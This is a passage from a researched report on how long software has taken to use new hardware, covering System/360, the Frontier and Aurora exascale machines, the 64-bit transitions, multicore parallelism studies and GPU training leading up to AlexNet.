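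It also leaves out tuning, which makes the choice less stark than the table suggests, because a programmer can tune during the wait and then buy the faster chip. The two gains multiply, unless the tuning suits only the old chip. A year of a specialist's time may cost far more than a new computer, but a seller can spread that cost over thousands of copies of the program. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the waiting calculation, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

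The omission that matters most for software lag is that an old program may not get the new chip's full speed. Suppose a year's progress comes entirely from extra cores, so that 16 become about 25. By Amdahl's law, a program that is 90% parallel would then run only 1.15 times as fast, not 1.59 times. Waiting was a better strategy when each new processor sped up old programs unchanged.

### The move from mainframes to networks

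Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, tested what keeps users from switching to new kinds of computers. In the 1980s, large organisations ran their payrolls, reservations and accounts on mainframes, large central computers. By the end of the decade, client/server computing offered an alternative, in which personal computers deal with the user while smaller shared machines, the servers, hold the data. Technologists expected organisations to switch fairly quickly.

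The study used yearly surveys to follow 12,545 American sites that had a mainframe in 1989 until the end of 1994. These sites made up nearly 60% of all American mainframe users in 1989. By the end of 1994, 7,515 (60%) had added server-type machines, by the study's broader definition, but only 1,857 (15%) had given up their last mainframe. The true shares may be higher, because 2,549 sites dropped out of the surveys.

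Bresnahan and Greenstein then used statistical models to predict how long each site took to reach these milestones, based on its size, its industry and the software it ran in 1989. If benefits set the pace, the sites with the most complicated systems should have moved first, since they had the most to gain, but if the cost of adapting did, they should have moved last.

Sites that mainly did scientific calculations were the quickest to get their first servers, and sites that had written their own complicated database and communications systems were the slowest. The times they took differed by more than 25%. Engineering-minded industries such as oil and chemicals started and finished early, while banks, insurers, and state and local governments started and finished late. Bresnahan and Greenstein concluded that the bottleneck was "co-invention", their name for the work users do to invent a purpose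 for a new system and to change jobs and procedures around it. The early users' experience was also of little help to the later ones, because a bank could learn little from an oil company's laboratory.

Two popular explanations had less support. One was that computer departments were protecting their own positions. Among sites with complicated systems, those with more home-made software did start later, but they didn't take longer to remove their last mainframe, which they would have if the staff had been resisting. The other was that mainframe makers had trapped their customers. Close ties to a maker delayed the start but had little effect on the finish. Programs from independent companies that ran on only one kind of mainframe delayed sites more, and small companies often found that rewriting such programs for a niche market was unprofitable.

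The evidence for co-invention is indirect, because the surveys recorded machines and programs but not how offices were reorganised. A site with complicated home-made software has both more jobs to redesign and more code to rewrite, and the study cannot fully separate the two effects. Programmers can do the rewriting, so a shortage of them might account for part of the delay. Most large sites had programmers who understood mainframes, and people who knew the new systems usually cost more to employ.

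The supply of such people grew during the study, and Bresnahan and Greenstein believed that switching was getting easier. In their model, sites became less likely over time to take more than a year between adding servers and cutting mainframe capacity. But in their raw counts, these slow switches rose from 84 out of 357 in 1988–90 to 165 out of 332 in 1992–94. Tools also improved and standards became more settled in the same years, so even a clear speed-up would not have shown how much the extra programmers contributed.

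### Which delays more programmers could relieve

More programmers could help most directly by converting compilers, libraries and applications once the instruction set is settled. If a larger supply of programmers also halved the cost of the new version in the example above, the larger seller would break even when a tenth of its customers had the new machine, and the smaller seller when all of its customers did. If a bigger team could finish a year's tuning in six months, which is far from certain, the tuning would have to make the program only 1.26 times as fast, rather than 1.59 times, to beat waiting for a faster machine. More people might also find a parallel algorithm sooner, if one exists.

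The engineers who disagreed about C in 1992 had enough expertise, and a larger group with more old code to protect might have found it even harder to agree. Programmers can get customers to replace their computers sooner only by giving them a reason to. Many organisations also run an old and a new system side by side until they trust the new one, sometimes for many months, and extra staff can shorten such a trial only so far. When a bank has to redesign its clerks' jobs around a new system, its managers and clerks do much of the work.

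## Can software be ready before the hardware ships?

Much of the software work for a new machine can begin before the machine exists. In co-development, engineers design the hardware and software together so that programmers have something to run when the first machine arrives. IBM tried this with its System/360 computers in the 1960s but still delivered the main operating system late. American national laboratories did better with Frontier, the supercomputer ranked fastest in the world in 2022. One reason was that its programmers had less to write from scratch.

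### Programming a machine that nobody has

At first, programmers have only a description of the machine. *Challenges and Recommendations for Preparing HPC Applications for Exascale* (2015) discussed exascale computers, which can do at least 10¹⁸ operations per second, years before anyone had built one. At the time, few programs could make full use of even petaflop machines, which are a thousand times slower. The paper proposed an "abstract machine model", a simplified description whose figures programmers correct as they learn more about the design. They can use the model to check, for example, whether a program has enough parallel work for the planned number of processors, but not to predict whether the plan will change.

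A simulator is a program that imitates the new chip on an existing computer, one instruction at a time. Compiler writers can use it to check that their compiler produces correct code before the chip exists. But simulators are slow. If each imitated instruction takes 1,000 real ones and the two chips are equally fast, a minute's work on the new chip takes almost 17 hours in the simulator. This makes it practical to test a short routine but not a full climate model. A simulator also gives little idea of how fast a program will run unless it imitates the caches and the network, which slows it further.

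Programmers can also practise on an existing machine of a similar design. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, uses AMD graphics processors, while its predecessor, Summit, used Nvidia's. Many programs for Summit relied on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors, so AMD offered a similar system called HIP and a tool that converts most CUDA code automatically. *Experiences Readying Applications for Exascale* (Bauman, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which Oak Ridge staff converted a set of small programs and ran them on Summit. The converted programs averaged 99.8% of the originals' speed. This showed that the conversion worked, but not how well the programs would run on AMD's chips, because on an Nvidia chip a HIP program becomes an ordinary CUDA program.

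Programmers need a prototype to get software ready before the hardware ships. Frontier's teams had several generations of early machines, with successive versions of AMD's chips. The last, Crusher, was equivalent to 1.5 Frontier cabinets. OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that runs Frontier, also gave selected users early access to help stress-test the system (OLCF, 2022).

The prototypes exposed faults that programmers could hardly have found from a description. The cosmology program HACC needed both HIP and OpenMP, a standard way of spreading loops across processors, but early compilers could not fully handle the two together. One of HACC's six important kernels also ran slower than on Summit, because AMD's chips process threads in groups of 64 and Nvidia's in groups of 32. LAMMPS, which simulates molecules, crashed occasionally, and a tiny change to the program could move the crash to a different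 line. Its programmers had to work closely with AMD's compiler experts to trace the fault to how the compiler handled registers, the small stores that hold the numbers in use.

Some problems appear only on the full-size machine. According to *Frontier* (2023), a paper on the supercomputer's design, each network connection carried about 17.5 billion bytes per second between computers in the same group of 128, but only about 3 billion when all the traffic ran between groups. A prototype of one or two cabinets has few or no links between groups. The full machine also had a failure roughly every four hours, with memory and power supplies among the main causes. If parts fail at random, a prototype with 1% of the parts would run for more than two weeks between failures, so a program that can't recover from a failure might pass every test.

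### Running the old programs

A computer maker can also spare customers the wait for new software by letting them run their old programs. This mattered a lot to IBM in the early 1960s, because its new System/360 line would not be compatible with any computer it had sold before. Late in 1963 Honeywell brought out a rival machine with a program called Liberator, which translated software written for IBM's popular 1401. Within two months IBM's sales offices reported losing 196 customers.

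IBM had first tried translation too. Fred Brooks, who led the design of the new line, spent several months of 1962 on tools to convert old programs, but the further his team got, the less likely a comprehensive tool seemed. Then two engineers, Stuart Tucker and Larry Moss, noticed that the new computers had all the data paths and registers of the old ones and lacked only their instructions. IBM had put the new machines' control steps in read-only memory instead of fixed wiring, so it could add the old instruction sets cheaply. A System/360 could switch electronically to behaving like an older IBM computer, and it ran customers' programs faster than their existing machines did.

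This kind of emulation lets existing programs run on new hardware almost immediately. It does less for efficiency, because an old program can't use features its author didn't know about. System/360 customers, for example, needed a new operating system to run several jobs at once.

### IBM's late operating system

IBM's planners settled on the System/360 line at the end of 1961, and the company announced it in April 1964 with six processors. Some of the equipment shown at the announcement was made of wood. According to IBM, customers bought more than 1,000 machines in the first month. One operating system, OS/360, was supposed to run on every model.

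The Model 50 first shipped in August 1965. The first version of OS/360 appeared seven months later, at the end of March 1966, and could run only one job at a time. The most advanced version, for the largest machines, arrived in 1967 with many faults. IBM had also wanted the system to fit computers with 32 kilobytes of memory, but it needed 44 for even limited work. As the Computer History Museum recounts, IBM had to create three special operating systems for the smallest machines. (The hardware slipped as well. By the end of 1965, more than a quarter of the output of IBM's main component factory was failing inspection, which delayed shipments by two to four months.)

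The job was far larger than anything IBM's programmers had done. The 1401 came with 100,000 lines of code and System/360 with a million, which later grew to ten million. The software cost $500 million, up from an original estimate of $30 to $40 million. History of Computer Communications gives a higher early estimate of $125 million, made when IBM spent $10 million a year on programming. The requirements kept changing during much of the early work, and the same programmers also had to write software for the stopgap products IBM sold in the meantime. IBM eventually put more than 1,000 people on the job, and Brooks later argued that adding people to a late project makes it later.

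A related project shows how a change to the hardware can disrupt the software plan. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 6*, Humphrey, a former IBM manager, recalls that the company's largest customers were leaning towards a General Electric computer that many people could use at once. His team took about four days to design a rival, the Model 67, by modifying an existing System/360 model. General Motors then insisted on more virtual memory, a technique that lets programs use more memory than the machine physically has. Humphrey was told that the hardware change this required was straightforward. After studying it over a long weekend, the programmers estimated a delay of about three months, which Humphrey says he was foolish to believe.

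The first Model 67 shipped in May 1966. Its operating system, due at about the same time, was so late and unreliable that IBM cancelled it. The extra memory can't have been the only cause, since sharing a computer among many users was hard in any case. But the programmers had no finished machine to test their estimate on, and customers had already accepted a three-month delay based on it.

### Preparing for Frontier

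When Oak Ridge announced the contract for Frontier in May 2019, few, if any, applications were ready for an exascale machine, according to Bauman and colleagues. Oak Ridge chose eight programs and set each a target of four times its performance on Summit. The Exascale Computing Project, a larger effort by the US Department of Energy, prepared 24 applications and 70 pieces of supporting software. It set 11 of those applications a target of 50 times their performance on earlier machines, which ran at about 20 petaflops.

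The teams measured their progress on computers they already had. A report by the Exascale Computing Project (2020) recorded which parts of each program could run on machines with several accelerators per node (a node is one of the many computers that make up a supercomputer). At the end of 2021, reviewers again assessed the applications' maturity and speed, still on older systems (Exascale Computing Project, 2022).

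Programs also influenced the hardware and the libraries supplied with it. Frontier's designers expected most programs to keep their data in the graphics processors' memory, so they attached the network to those processors instead of to the main processor. AthenaPK, an astrophysics program, kept 96% of its ideal speed when running on 9,200 Frontier nodes, compared with 48% on 4,600 Summit nodes, and the paper on Frontier's design attributes the improvement to the new connections. The programmers of CoMet, which looks for similarities in large data sets, told AMD early on which library routines they needed, and AMD tuned those routines.

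These are some of the early results:

| Program | Subject | Compared with | Target | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIConGPU | Lasers and plasma | Summit | 4× | 4.7× |
| CoMet | Patterns in data | Summit | 4× | 5.2× |
| LSMS | Electrons in solids | Summit | 4× | 7.5× |
| Cholla | Gas in space | Summit | 4× | 20× |
| ExaSMR | Nuclear reactors | Titan | 50× | 70× |
| ExaSky | Cosmology | Theta | 50× | 234× |
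| WarpX | Particle accelerators | Cori | 50× | 500× |

The larger gains come in large part from comparing against an old machine. ExaSky, whose main program is HACC, gained a factor of 234 over Theta but only 4.2 over Summit. The gains also combine faster hardware with better programs. The two can be separated for LSMS, whose team simulated about a million atoms with the original program on 4,500 Summit nodes, the improved program on the same nodes, and the improved program on 8,192 Frontier nodes. On Summit, the improved program did 6.9 times as much useful work per second as the original, and moving it to Frontier multiplied that rate by 3.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from software changes that Summit could have used all along, which programmers made while preparing for its successor.

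In July 2022, WarpX became the first application to reach the 50-fold target, running on nearly all of Frontier. This was nine months before April 2023, when all the project's teams had access to the full system. By September 2023, five of the 11 applications had completed the formal review and four more were under review, according to the Exascale Computing Project (2023). *DOE Exascale Computing Project*, the closing report by the project's director (Diachin, 2024), lists nine as complete by February 2024, with gains of 70 to 3,467 times. The review took 4 to 13 weeks, so the programs reached their targets earlier than these dates suggest.

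Parts of the software were still unfinished in the spring of 2023. The compilers did not yet fully support the newer versions of OpenMP, and AMD's compiler for Fortran, an old language that many scientific programs still use, was further behind. The team behind Pele, a combustion program, had already switched from Fortran to C++, partly for this reason. The software for automatically moving files from fast storage to slow storage was not ready either. Users could work around most of these problems, and the project employed engineers who wrote temporary fixes while the makers dealt with the faults.

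Aurora, a second exascale computer, at Argonne National Laboratory, uses Intel chips and had a rougher start, with much of its software ready before the machine was. Installation finished in June 2023, and all the project's teams gained access that November. By May 2024, 13 application teams had their programs fully running, helped by practice on a smaller test system. But only two had shown their target performance, and engineers were still working on problems with storage, the network and some of the hardware.

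It is uncertain how far other users could expect the same. Bauman and colleagues describe the selected teams as sophisticated, with graphics processor experience, early machines and dedicated expert help. Andreas Kronfeld, a physicist at Fermilab, says in comments published by the Exascale Computing Project (2023) that this support and the prototypes would make advanced use of Frontier and Aurora "immediately possible". The dates for WarpX support his claim, although the project had an interest in publishing such praise. A small group without that help would have started much later.

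### When a special-purpose machine is worth the wait

Preparing software early can't make up for a machine whose design suits few programs. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec described trying to use a Connection Machine CM-2 in 1992, with 4,096 small processors linked in a grid. It was very good at calculations in which each processor mostly exchanges data with its neighbours. But Moravec's robot program had to combine sensor readings with a map, and the two used separate grids that had to be lined up repeatedly, each time in a different way. He tried half a dozen ways of fitting the program to the machine, but the processors spent so long passing data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS. His desktop computer ran at 20 MIPS, so two of those would have served him as well, for far less money and trouble. He wrote that other users had the same experience and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories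 were little used.

He had tried this while visiting Thinking Machines, which made the CM-2, so lack of access to experts was probably not the problem. More programmers might have found a seventh way to arrange the data, but the links between processors would still have been slow.

Dan Clemmensen, another commentator, pointed to Deep Blue as a counterexample. IBM's chess computer combined a general-purpose machine with 256 special circuits for evaluating chess positions. Moravec estimated that it was about 6,000 times as powerful as an ordinary researcher's computer. At 18 months per doubling, ordinary computers would have needed almost 19 years to catch up, whereas they needed only 18 months to make up the CM-2's twofold advantage.

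The same arithmetic gives a rough test for any special-purpose machine. If the machine takes five years to become usable, as Moravec recalled, it has to start out more than ten times as fast at its task as an ordinary computer to be worth the wait. Chess machines passed easily because their circuits repeated one well-understood job millions of times a second.

Clemmensen wanted the same advantage for tasks other than chess. He guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could hold one evaluator, so less than $6,000 of extra hardware would give a good desktop computer Deep Blue's power for whatever task its owner chose. He acknowledged that the chips would still need programming, which he called "merely" a small matter. Moravec agreed that special hardware is sometimes worthwhile and gave modems and graphics chips as further examples, but he thought the advantage might not last. Motorola was already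 giving up hardware modems because ordinary processors could do the work in software. Graphics chips, however, kept their advantage and later became the main hardware for AI.

### How much of the lag remained

The cases differ too much for a strict comparison, but the dates show roughly what preparation bought.

| Case | Preparation | Lag after users got the machine | People involved early |
|---|---|---|---|
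| System/360 | 3½ years | 7 months to the first OS/360; 17 to 28 months to the most advanced version | More than 1,000 programmers at the peak |
| Model 67 | About 1½ years | IBM cancelled the planned operating system | Not known |
| Frontier | 4 years from the contract | None for WarpX; at most 10 months for nine of 11 applications to reach 50× | 361 project users by the end of 2023 |
| Aurora | Up to 7 years | 13 application teams running within 6 months, two at their targets | 142 users on the test system |
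| Special machines for robot vision | Not known | About 5 years, from Moravec's memory | A handful of laboratories |

Deep Blue has no row because it existed to run one program, so there was no queue of other software waiting to be converted.

The amount of new software probably mattered more than the number of people with early access. IBM had about three times as many programmers as Frontier had project users, yet its customers waited longer. IBM's staff wrote a new kind of operating system for a new instruction set, while Frontier ran a version of Linux, HIP closely resembled CUDA, and many of the programs already worked on Summit.

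Co-development is best at removing the time to working software. Programmers can find many errors in advance on a simulator or a similar older machine, and emulation can keep old programs running from the first day. Co-development usually can't remove all of the time to efficient software, because the last stages of tuning need the real chip and, for the largest programs, the whole machine. The exascale teams shortened this stage with prototypes and expert help. Their targets were speed-ups over older machines, so meeting them doesn't show what share of Frontier's peak they reached.

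The time to new uses is the hardest to shorten in advance. Frontier's users did run some calculations that had been impossible before, including a simulation of turbulence with 35 trillion grid points, more than any other computer had the memory for. But the simulation's team had decided years earlier what to simulate, and already had a program that did it on a smaller scale. Two of System/360's most important programs had no such preparation. IBM's field staff, who were installing the machines and helping customers use them, wrote IMS, a database manager, and CICS, a system for handling customers' transactions, because OS/360 didn't offer everything those customers needed.

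## How long did software take after earlier hardware jumps?

Most programmers get a new machine when everyone else does, without a prototype or help from the chip maker's engineers. After past jumps in general-purpose hardware, their software took anywhere from no time to more than a decade to use the new power. The cases differ mainly in how much of an existing program had to change. Faster clocks required no changes. Longer memory addresses required new operating systems and libraries, but often only small changes to applications. Extra cores required programmers to reorganise the work inside each program. Five years after multicore chips reached the desktop, most desktop programs still kept only about two cores busy.

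### Faster clocks

A processor's clock sets how many steps the processor takes each second. If a new chip's clock runs twice as fast and its memory keeps up, an old program finishes in half the time with no changes to its code. *Parallelism on the Desktop* (Pankratius, Schulte and Keutzer, 2011) describes nearly 20 years in which desktop programmers could write sequential code, which does one thing after another, and still see dramatic gains from each new chip.

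Old programs got most of the speed that chip makers added over the decades in this way. In slides titled *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, Hennessy (2019) breaks down 40 years of progress in microprocessors, which made them roughly a million times faster:

| Source of the gain | Change | Factor | Could old programs use it unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 3 MHz to 4 GHz | About 1,300 | Yes |
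| Instructions run at the same time | From 4–10 clock ticks per instruction to 4 or more instructions per tick | 10–20 | Mostly |
| Length of the numbers handled in one step | 8 to 64 bits | 4 | No |
| Cores | 1 to 32 | 32 | No |

The second row also needed little from programmers, because the processor itself looks for neighbouring instructions that don't depend on each other. The first two rows multiply to at least 13,000, and the last two to 128. A program unchanged since the 1970s could therefore run thousands of times faster, but it would miss the factor of 128 from the last two rows.

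For faster clocks, the time to working software and the time to efficient software were both close to zero, though someone still had to invent new uses for the extra speed. These easy gains ended in about 2005, when faster clocks made chips use more power than an affordable package could handle.

### From 16 bits to 32

A processor with longer addresses can reach more memory. A 16-bit address can reach only 65,536 bytes (64 KB), compared with 4 GB for a 32-bit address. If a program needs more memory than its addresses can reach, it can't use the extra, even if the computer has plenty, unless the programmer splits the program into pieces.

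The PDP-11, a minicomputer that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) introduced in 1970, had 16-bit addresses. By 1976 the largest model could hold 4 MB of memory, but each program could use only 64 KB for instructions and 64 KB for data. DEC's 32-bit VAX followed in 1977. According to Mashey, it was only moderately faster than the best PDP-11, but its larger address space was a major improvement. A version of the Unix operating system for the VAX appeared in 1978, about a year after the hardware.

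Unix was fairly easy to move to new machines because its developers had rewritten it in C in 1973, and programmers had already moved it to another 32-bit machine in 1977. Only about 600 Unix systems existed, so few customers had old programs they needed to keep running. During the 1980s, 32-bit software became the norm on Unix machines.

Personal computers had far more old software. Intel's 16-bit 8086 (1978) could reach more than 64 KB by dividing memory into segments, but programmers then had to choose among several ways of arranging a program, each with its own libraries and compiler settings. The 80286 (1982) could in principle use 16 MB, but its restrictions kept most systems at 1 MB. The 80386, which Mashey dates to 1986, let a program treat memory as one continuous range of 32-bit addresses. It also ran everything written for the 8086.

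Existing programs therefore worked on the new machines immediately. This compatibility gave sellers little reason to hurry to release 32-bit software, because a 16-bit program ran on both old and new machines, while a 32-bit one ran only on the new ones. Mashey doesn't say when most PC software became 32-bit, but he reports that ordinary Windows XP still ran 16-bit Windows programs 20 years after the 80386 came out, and that Microsoft dropped support for them only in the 64-bit edition.

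Those 20 years measure how long old programs stayed in use, and new programs can appear much sooner. IBM's System/360 mainframes used 24-bit addresses, and programmers stored other data in the remaining 8 bits of each 32-bit word. IBM introduced 31-bit addresses in 1983. In 2006 Mashey discovered that people were still running a large program from 1970 in 24-bit mode, because it wouldn't run any other way. The program had gone 23 years without using the longer addresses, but it may never have needed more memory.

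### From 32 bits to 64

The next move, from 32-bit to 64-bit, is better documented because Mashey gives dates for several makers' 64-bit hardware and for the operating systems that could run 64-bit programs on it. The gap between the two dates is how long working software took to arrive. Most of these machines could run older 32-bit programs from the first day.

| Maker | 64-bit hardware | Operating system for 64-bit programs | Gap |
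|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Graphics | Early 1992 | Late 1994 | Nearly 3 years |
| DEC | Late 1992 | Late 1992 | None |
| Sun | 1995 | 1998 | About 3 years |
| Hewlett-Packard | 1996 | 1997 | About 1 year |
| IBM (RS64) | 1997 | 1997 | Less than a year |
| Intel (Itanium) | 2001 | 2002 (Windows) | About 1 year |
| AMD | 2003 | 2005 (Windows) | About 2 years |

DEC avoided the gap because its Alpha chip was new and had no 32-bit programs of its own to support. The company could go straight to 64 bits and maintain a single version of everything. Silicon Graphics and Sun had customers with 32-bit programs, so they needed systems that ran both 32-bit and 64-bit programs.

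The length of the delay for PCs depends heavily on the starting date. Windows for 64-bit PCs came out 13 years after Silicon Graphics shipped the first 64-bit microprocessor, but only two years after AMD gave PC owners a 64-bit chip. Most of the 13 years was therefore a delay in hardware, which Mashey attributes to PC makers' priorities, since they had less use for huge memories than server makers did. He also suggests that Intel's emphasis on Itanium may have held up its 64-bit PC chips.

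Ordinary software took longer. By 2006, 4 GB of memory could cost less than $400, and Mashey thought support for 64-bit programs should already have been mature and widespread. He complained that for many years people could buy memory but couldn't conveniently use it, or couldn't buy an application that used it.

Many sellers had good reasons to wait, however. Supporting two versions cost money, and the new one might be slower. Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, pointed out that addresses and whole numbers take up twice as much space at 64 bits, so only half as many fit in the processor's cache.

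In *What is a 64-bit microprocessor?*, Mashey (1991) explained to readers of the magazine BYTE why they might want such a chip in a personal computer. In a later note on the article, he admitted that he had not predicted how important the chips would be for internet routers, or that a cheap games console, the Nintendo 64, would use one by 1996, about four years after the first 64-bit microprocessors shipped. He added that makers of devices like these can switch to 64-bit chips more easily than makers of general-purpose computers. A likely reason is that a console's owner has no old programs to keep using.

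### Several cores on one chip

When clock speeds stopped rising, Intel and AMD began to sell desktop chips with two cores, and by 2010 some chips had eight. Programmers already had methods for dividing a program into parallel tasks, which *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024) traces to the 1950s and 1960s. One technique, from 1960, keeps two processes from using the same piece of memory at once. Servers had also used several processors for years, since requests from different customers are easy to divide among them. It was less certain that desktop programs could use the extra cores, and three studies have measured how well they did.

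The studies count threads. A thread is a sequence of instructions that can run alongside others in the same program. A program with 20 threads can keep 20 cores busy, but only if all the threads have work to do at the same moment. Thread-level parallelism (TLP) is the average number of threads running at once, leaving out the time when the computer is idle. If *c*ᵢ is the share of time in which exactly *i* threads are running, and *n* is the most the machine can run, then

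TLP = (1·*c*₁ + 2·*c*₂ + … + *n*·*c*ₙ) / (1 − *c*₀)

For example, during a test of Microsoft Word in 2010, no thread was running 74% of the time, one was running 22% of the time, and two were running 4% of the time. Dividing 0.22 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.30 by 0.26, the share of time when at least one thread was running, gives a TLP of about 1.2. Without the division, the result would be 0.3, which mostly reflects how often the computer was waiting for the user.

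#### The first study, before multicore chips

*Automatic Monitoring for Interactive Performance and Power Reduction* (Flautner, 2001) describes how Flautner and his colleagues developed this measure. At the time, a desktop computer with two processors needed two separate chips, and few people had such a computer. The team measured 52 workloads on the Windows NT, Linux and BeOS operating systems. The programs used many threads, but only a moderate number ran at the same time. Flautner judged that desktop users could benefit from two processors but not from four.

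He also checked whether users would notice the second processor. On Linux, it shortened noticeable waits by 22% on average, and by 29% when music was playing in the background. Two processors can at best halve a wait, so the 22% reduction was a little under half of the possible benefit.

#### Five years after the first desktop multicore chips

Blake, Dreslinski and colleagues repeated the work ten years later in *Evolution of Thread-Level Parallelism in Desktop Applications* (2010). Their Mac Pro had eight cores that could each run two threads, so the highest possible TLP was 16. A person carried out a fixed set of tasks by hand at least five times in each of 17 programs, under Windows 7 or Apple's OS X, and usually both. They repeated the Windows tests on a cheap computer with an Intel Atom chip, which could run four threads.

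| Type of program | Examples | Average TLP, Mac Pro (at most 16) | Average TLP, Atom (at most 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Word, Excel, Adobe Reader | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Music and video playback | iTunes, QuickTime | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 3D games | Call of Duty 4, Crysis | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Web browsing | Firefox, Safari | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Image editing | Photoshop, Maya | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Video editing and conversion | Handbrake, PowerDirector | 7.4 | 3.6 |

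Blake and colleagues concluded that two or three cores were enough for all but a few specialised programs. Office programs used the Mac Pro's 16 threads only as much as Amdahl's law predicts for a program that can spread 18% of its work across them. The equivalent figure for video programs was 92%.

The programs had plenty of threads. Photoshop had an average of 75 during its test, but a TLP of only about 2. Firefox created 522 threads, most of them short-lived. The researchers think programmers create threads mainly to keep their code organised, for example by separating the part that draws menus from the part that does the work. In many programs, one thread also does most of the work while the others handle small jobs. A trace of Call of Duty 4 shows one main thread that repeatedly starts several short tasks.

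Blake and colleagues used the Atom computer to test another possible explanation for the low parallelism. On a fast processor, each task might finish so quickly that it rarely overlaps with the next, even if the program allows them to run at the same time. A core of the Atom ran at about 30% of the speed of one in the Mac Pro, so tasks lasted longer and were more likely to overlap. But the TLP of office programs rose only from 1.2 to 1.4, even though the tester had to wait for the computer much more often. Blake and colleagues therefore attribute most of the low parallelism to the software. They allow that some of it may be inherent in the tasks, in which case no programmer could remove it.

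Video conversion gets faster with more cores because the work divides easily among them. Handbrake, a program that converts films between formats, processed 12.5 frames per second on two cores, 26 on four and 53 on eight. Letting each core run two threads raised the rate to 75. Handbrake's thread-level parallelism (TLP) stayed at 8 or 9 on the full machine because its video compression method couldn't keep many more threads busy. A parallel program for decoding video was a research project in 2000, but ordinary video players used this kind of code by 2010.

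Video programs were also early to use graphics processors for work other than graphics. Badaboom, another video converter, used CUDA, which Nvidia had unveiled in 2006. With a high-end card, it was 25% faster than Handbrake running on all eight cores, but with a cheap card it was slower than Handbrake running on four. The games in the study kept the graphics processor busy 69% of the time, while most of the other programs left it largely idle.

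Browsers were further behind. In 2000 they spent most of their time waiting for the network, but by 2010 they were often waiting for the processor, so parallel code could have sped them up. Jenista (2010), in a summary of the *2nd USENIX Workshop on Hot Topics in Parallelism (HotPar '10)*, reports that in June of that year researchers from Intel and the University of California, Irvine, were still exploring how to parallelise Firefox's page layout.

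TLP can also make software look better or worse than it is. It counts every thread on the computer, including those that don't help the user. Much of the gain in office programs' TLP since 2000 came from virus scanners running on other cores. On OS X, the browsers had a higher TLP when the tester went from one page to the next than when he opened them in separate tabs, because leaving a page started a thread that cleaned up memory. Photoshop's TLP had fallen since 2000, partly because faster cores finished its work sooner.

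#### Fourteen years after

The third study, *Parallelism Analysis of Prominent Desktop Applications* (Feng, Pal and colleagues, 2019), found an average TLP of 3.1. Most of the programs reached a TLP of 12 at some moment, so they could use many cores for at least part of a task. Graphics processors were still more powerful than most programs needed, though some newer programs, such as cryptocurrency miners, used them fully. Feng and colleagues concluded that software had become better at using the hardware but could still improve.

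The average number of busy threads rose only from about 2 to 3.1 over nine more years of experience with multicore chips. The rise is hard to interpret as a rate of progress, because the two studies used different computers and partly different programs. A few highly parallel programs can also raise an average a lot, as video conversion did in 2010.

Multicore chips had working software from the start, since old programs ran on a single core and many were already multithreaded. If the threshold for efficient software is using half of the available threads, Handbrake reached it within five years, and Word was far below it. The threshold also rose as chip makers added cores. A program that can keep two threads busy makes good use of a dual-core chip from 2005 but uses only a quarter of an eight-core chip from 2010, so programmers would have had to keep improving their programs to maintain the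 same utilisation.

### The cases compared

| Jump | Hardware date | First working software | Ordinary software | What users waited for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster clocks | Repeatedly, until about 2005 | Same day | Same day | Nothing |
| 32-bit VAX | 1977 | 1978 (Unix) | During the 1980s | A converted operating system |
| 32-bit 80386 | 1986 | Same day for 16-bit programs | No clear date; 16-bit programs still in use after 20 years | Sellers to stop writing for older PCs |
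| 64-bit servers | 1992 | 1992 (DEC) to 1994 (Silicon Graphics) | Several years later | Operating systems, compilers and libraries |
| 64-bit PCs | 2003 | 2005 (Windows) | Still incomplete in 2006 | 64-bit versions of Windows and applications |
| Multicore desktop chips | 2005 | Same day, mostly on one core | About 2 threads busy in 2010 and 3.1 in 2019 | Programs whose threads work at the same time |

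Averaging these lags would be a mistake because famous cases are a biased sample. People remember a machine partly because software for it eventually arrived. The Connection Machines that Moravec saw standing idle in AI laboratories never got most of the software they needed, and omitting such failures makes the typical lag look too short. But histories also omit hundreds of chips that simply ran existing software 30% faster from the start, which makes the lag look too long.

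Comparisons within a single jump are more reliable than comparisons between jumps, because the hardware and the date are the same. On the same eight cores in 2010, Handbrake kept more than eight threads busy and Word barely more than one. In the move to 64 bits, the Fortran programs that customers converted within a day needed far less work than programs that relied heavily on numbers being a certain size. In both cases, the programs that needed less reorganisation had the shorter lag, and the amount of reorganisation needed separates short lags from long ones better than any other property.

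The main rival explanation is the installed base of older computers. It explains well why 16-bit programs lasted so long and why there was a gap at Sun, but not why progress with multicore chips was slow. By 2010 computers with several cores were the norm, so a seller who wrote for them could reach most customers, yet the typical program still used about two cores.

A shortage of programmers who could write parallel code may have contributed to the delay, but the three studies measured programs, not programmers. More such programmers would probably have made little difference to Word, which was already fast enough on a good computer and may have had little work to divide. They could have helped more with browsers, because users were waiting for the processor and researchers were still looking for ways to share the work among its cores.

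## How quickly has AI software used each new generation of chips?

Neural networks suit parallel hardware better than most desktop programs do, because most of their work is matrix multiplication, which divides easily among many processors. Still, about eight years passed between early attempts to train them on graphics processors and AlexNet, the network that convinced researchers in 2012 that the approach worked. Recent delays have been shorter. On Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, open-source programmers took between one and two years to pass 70% of peak speed on attention, the most computationally demanding operation in language models. Nvidia's own programmers got good results sooner.

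### From graphics chips to AlexNet

The methods used to train neural networks existed long before suitable machines did. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets by working through examples. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting weights, to 1963. Researchers reinvented it twice, and in 1989 they combined it with the layered design that later image classifiers used.

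Graphics processors do many simple calculations at once, because drawing a picture means repeating the same calculation for many pixels. Hooker cites work from 2004 and 2006 on running neural networks on them. At the time, programmers had to write the calculation as a drawing task. In 2007 Nvidia introduced CUDA, which let them program the chips in a version of C instead. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues used graphics processors to train AlexNet, which did far better than earlier programs on ImageNet, a test of image recognition. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls AlexNet the tipping point for deep learning.

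This new use came five years after CUDA and eight years after the 2004 work. Counting from 1989 gives 23 years, but that measures how long the idea existed before there was a suitable machine.

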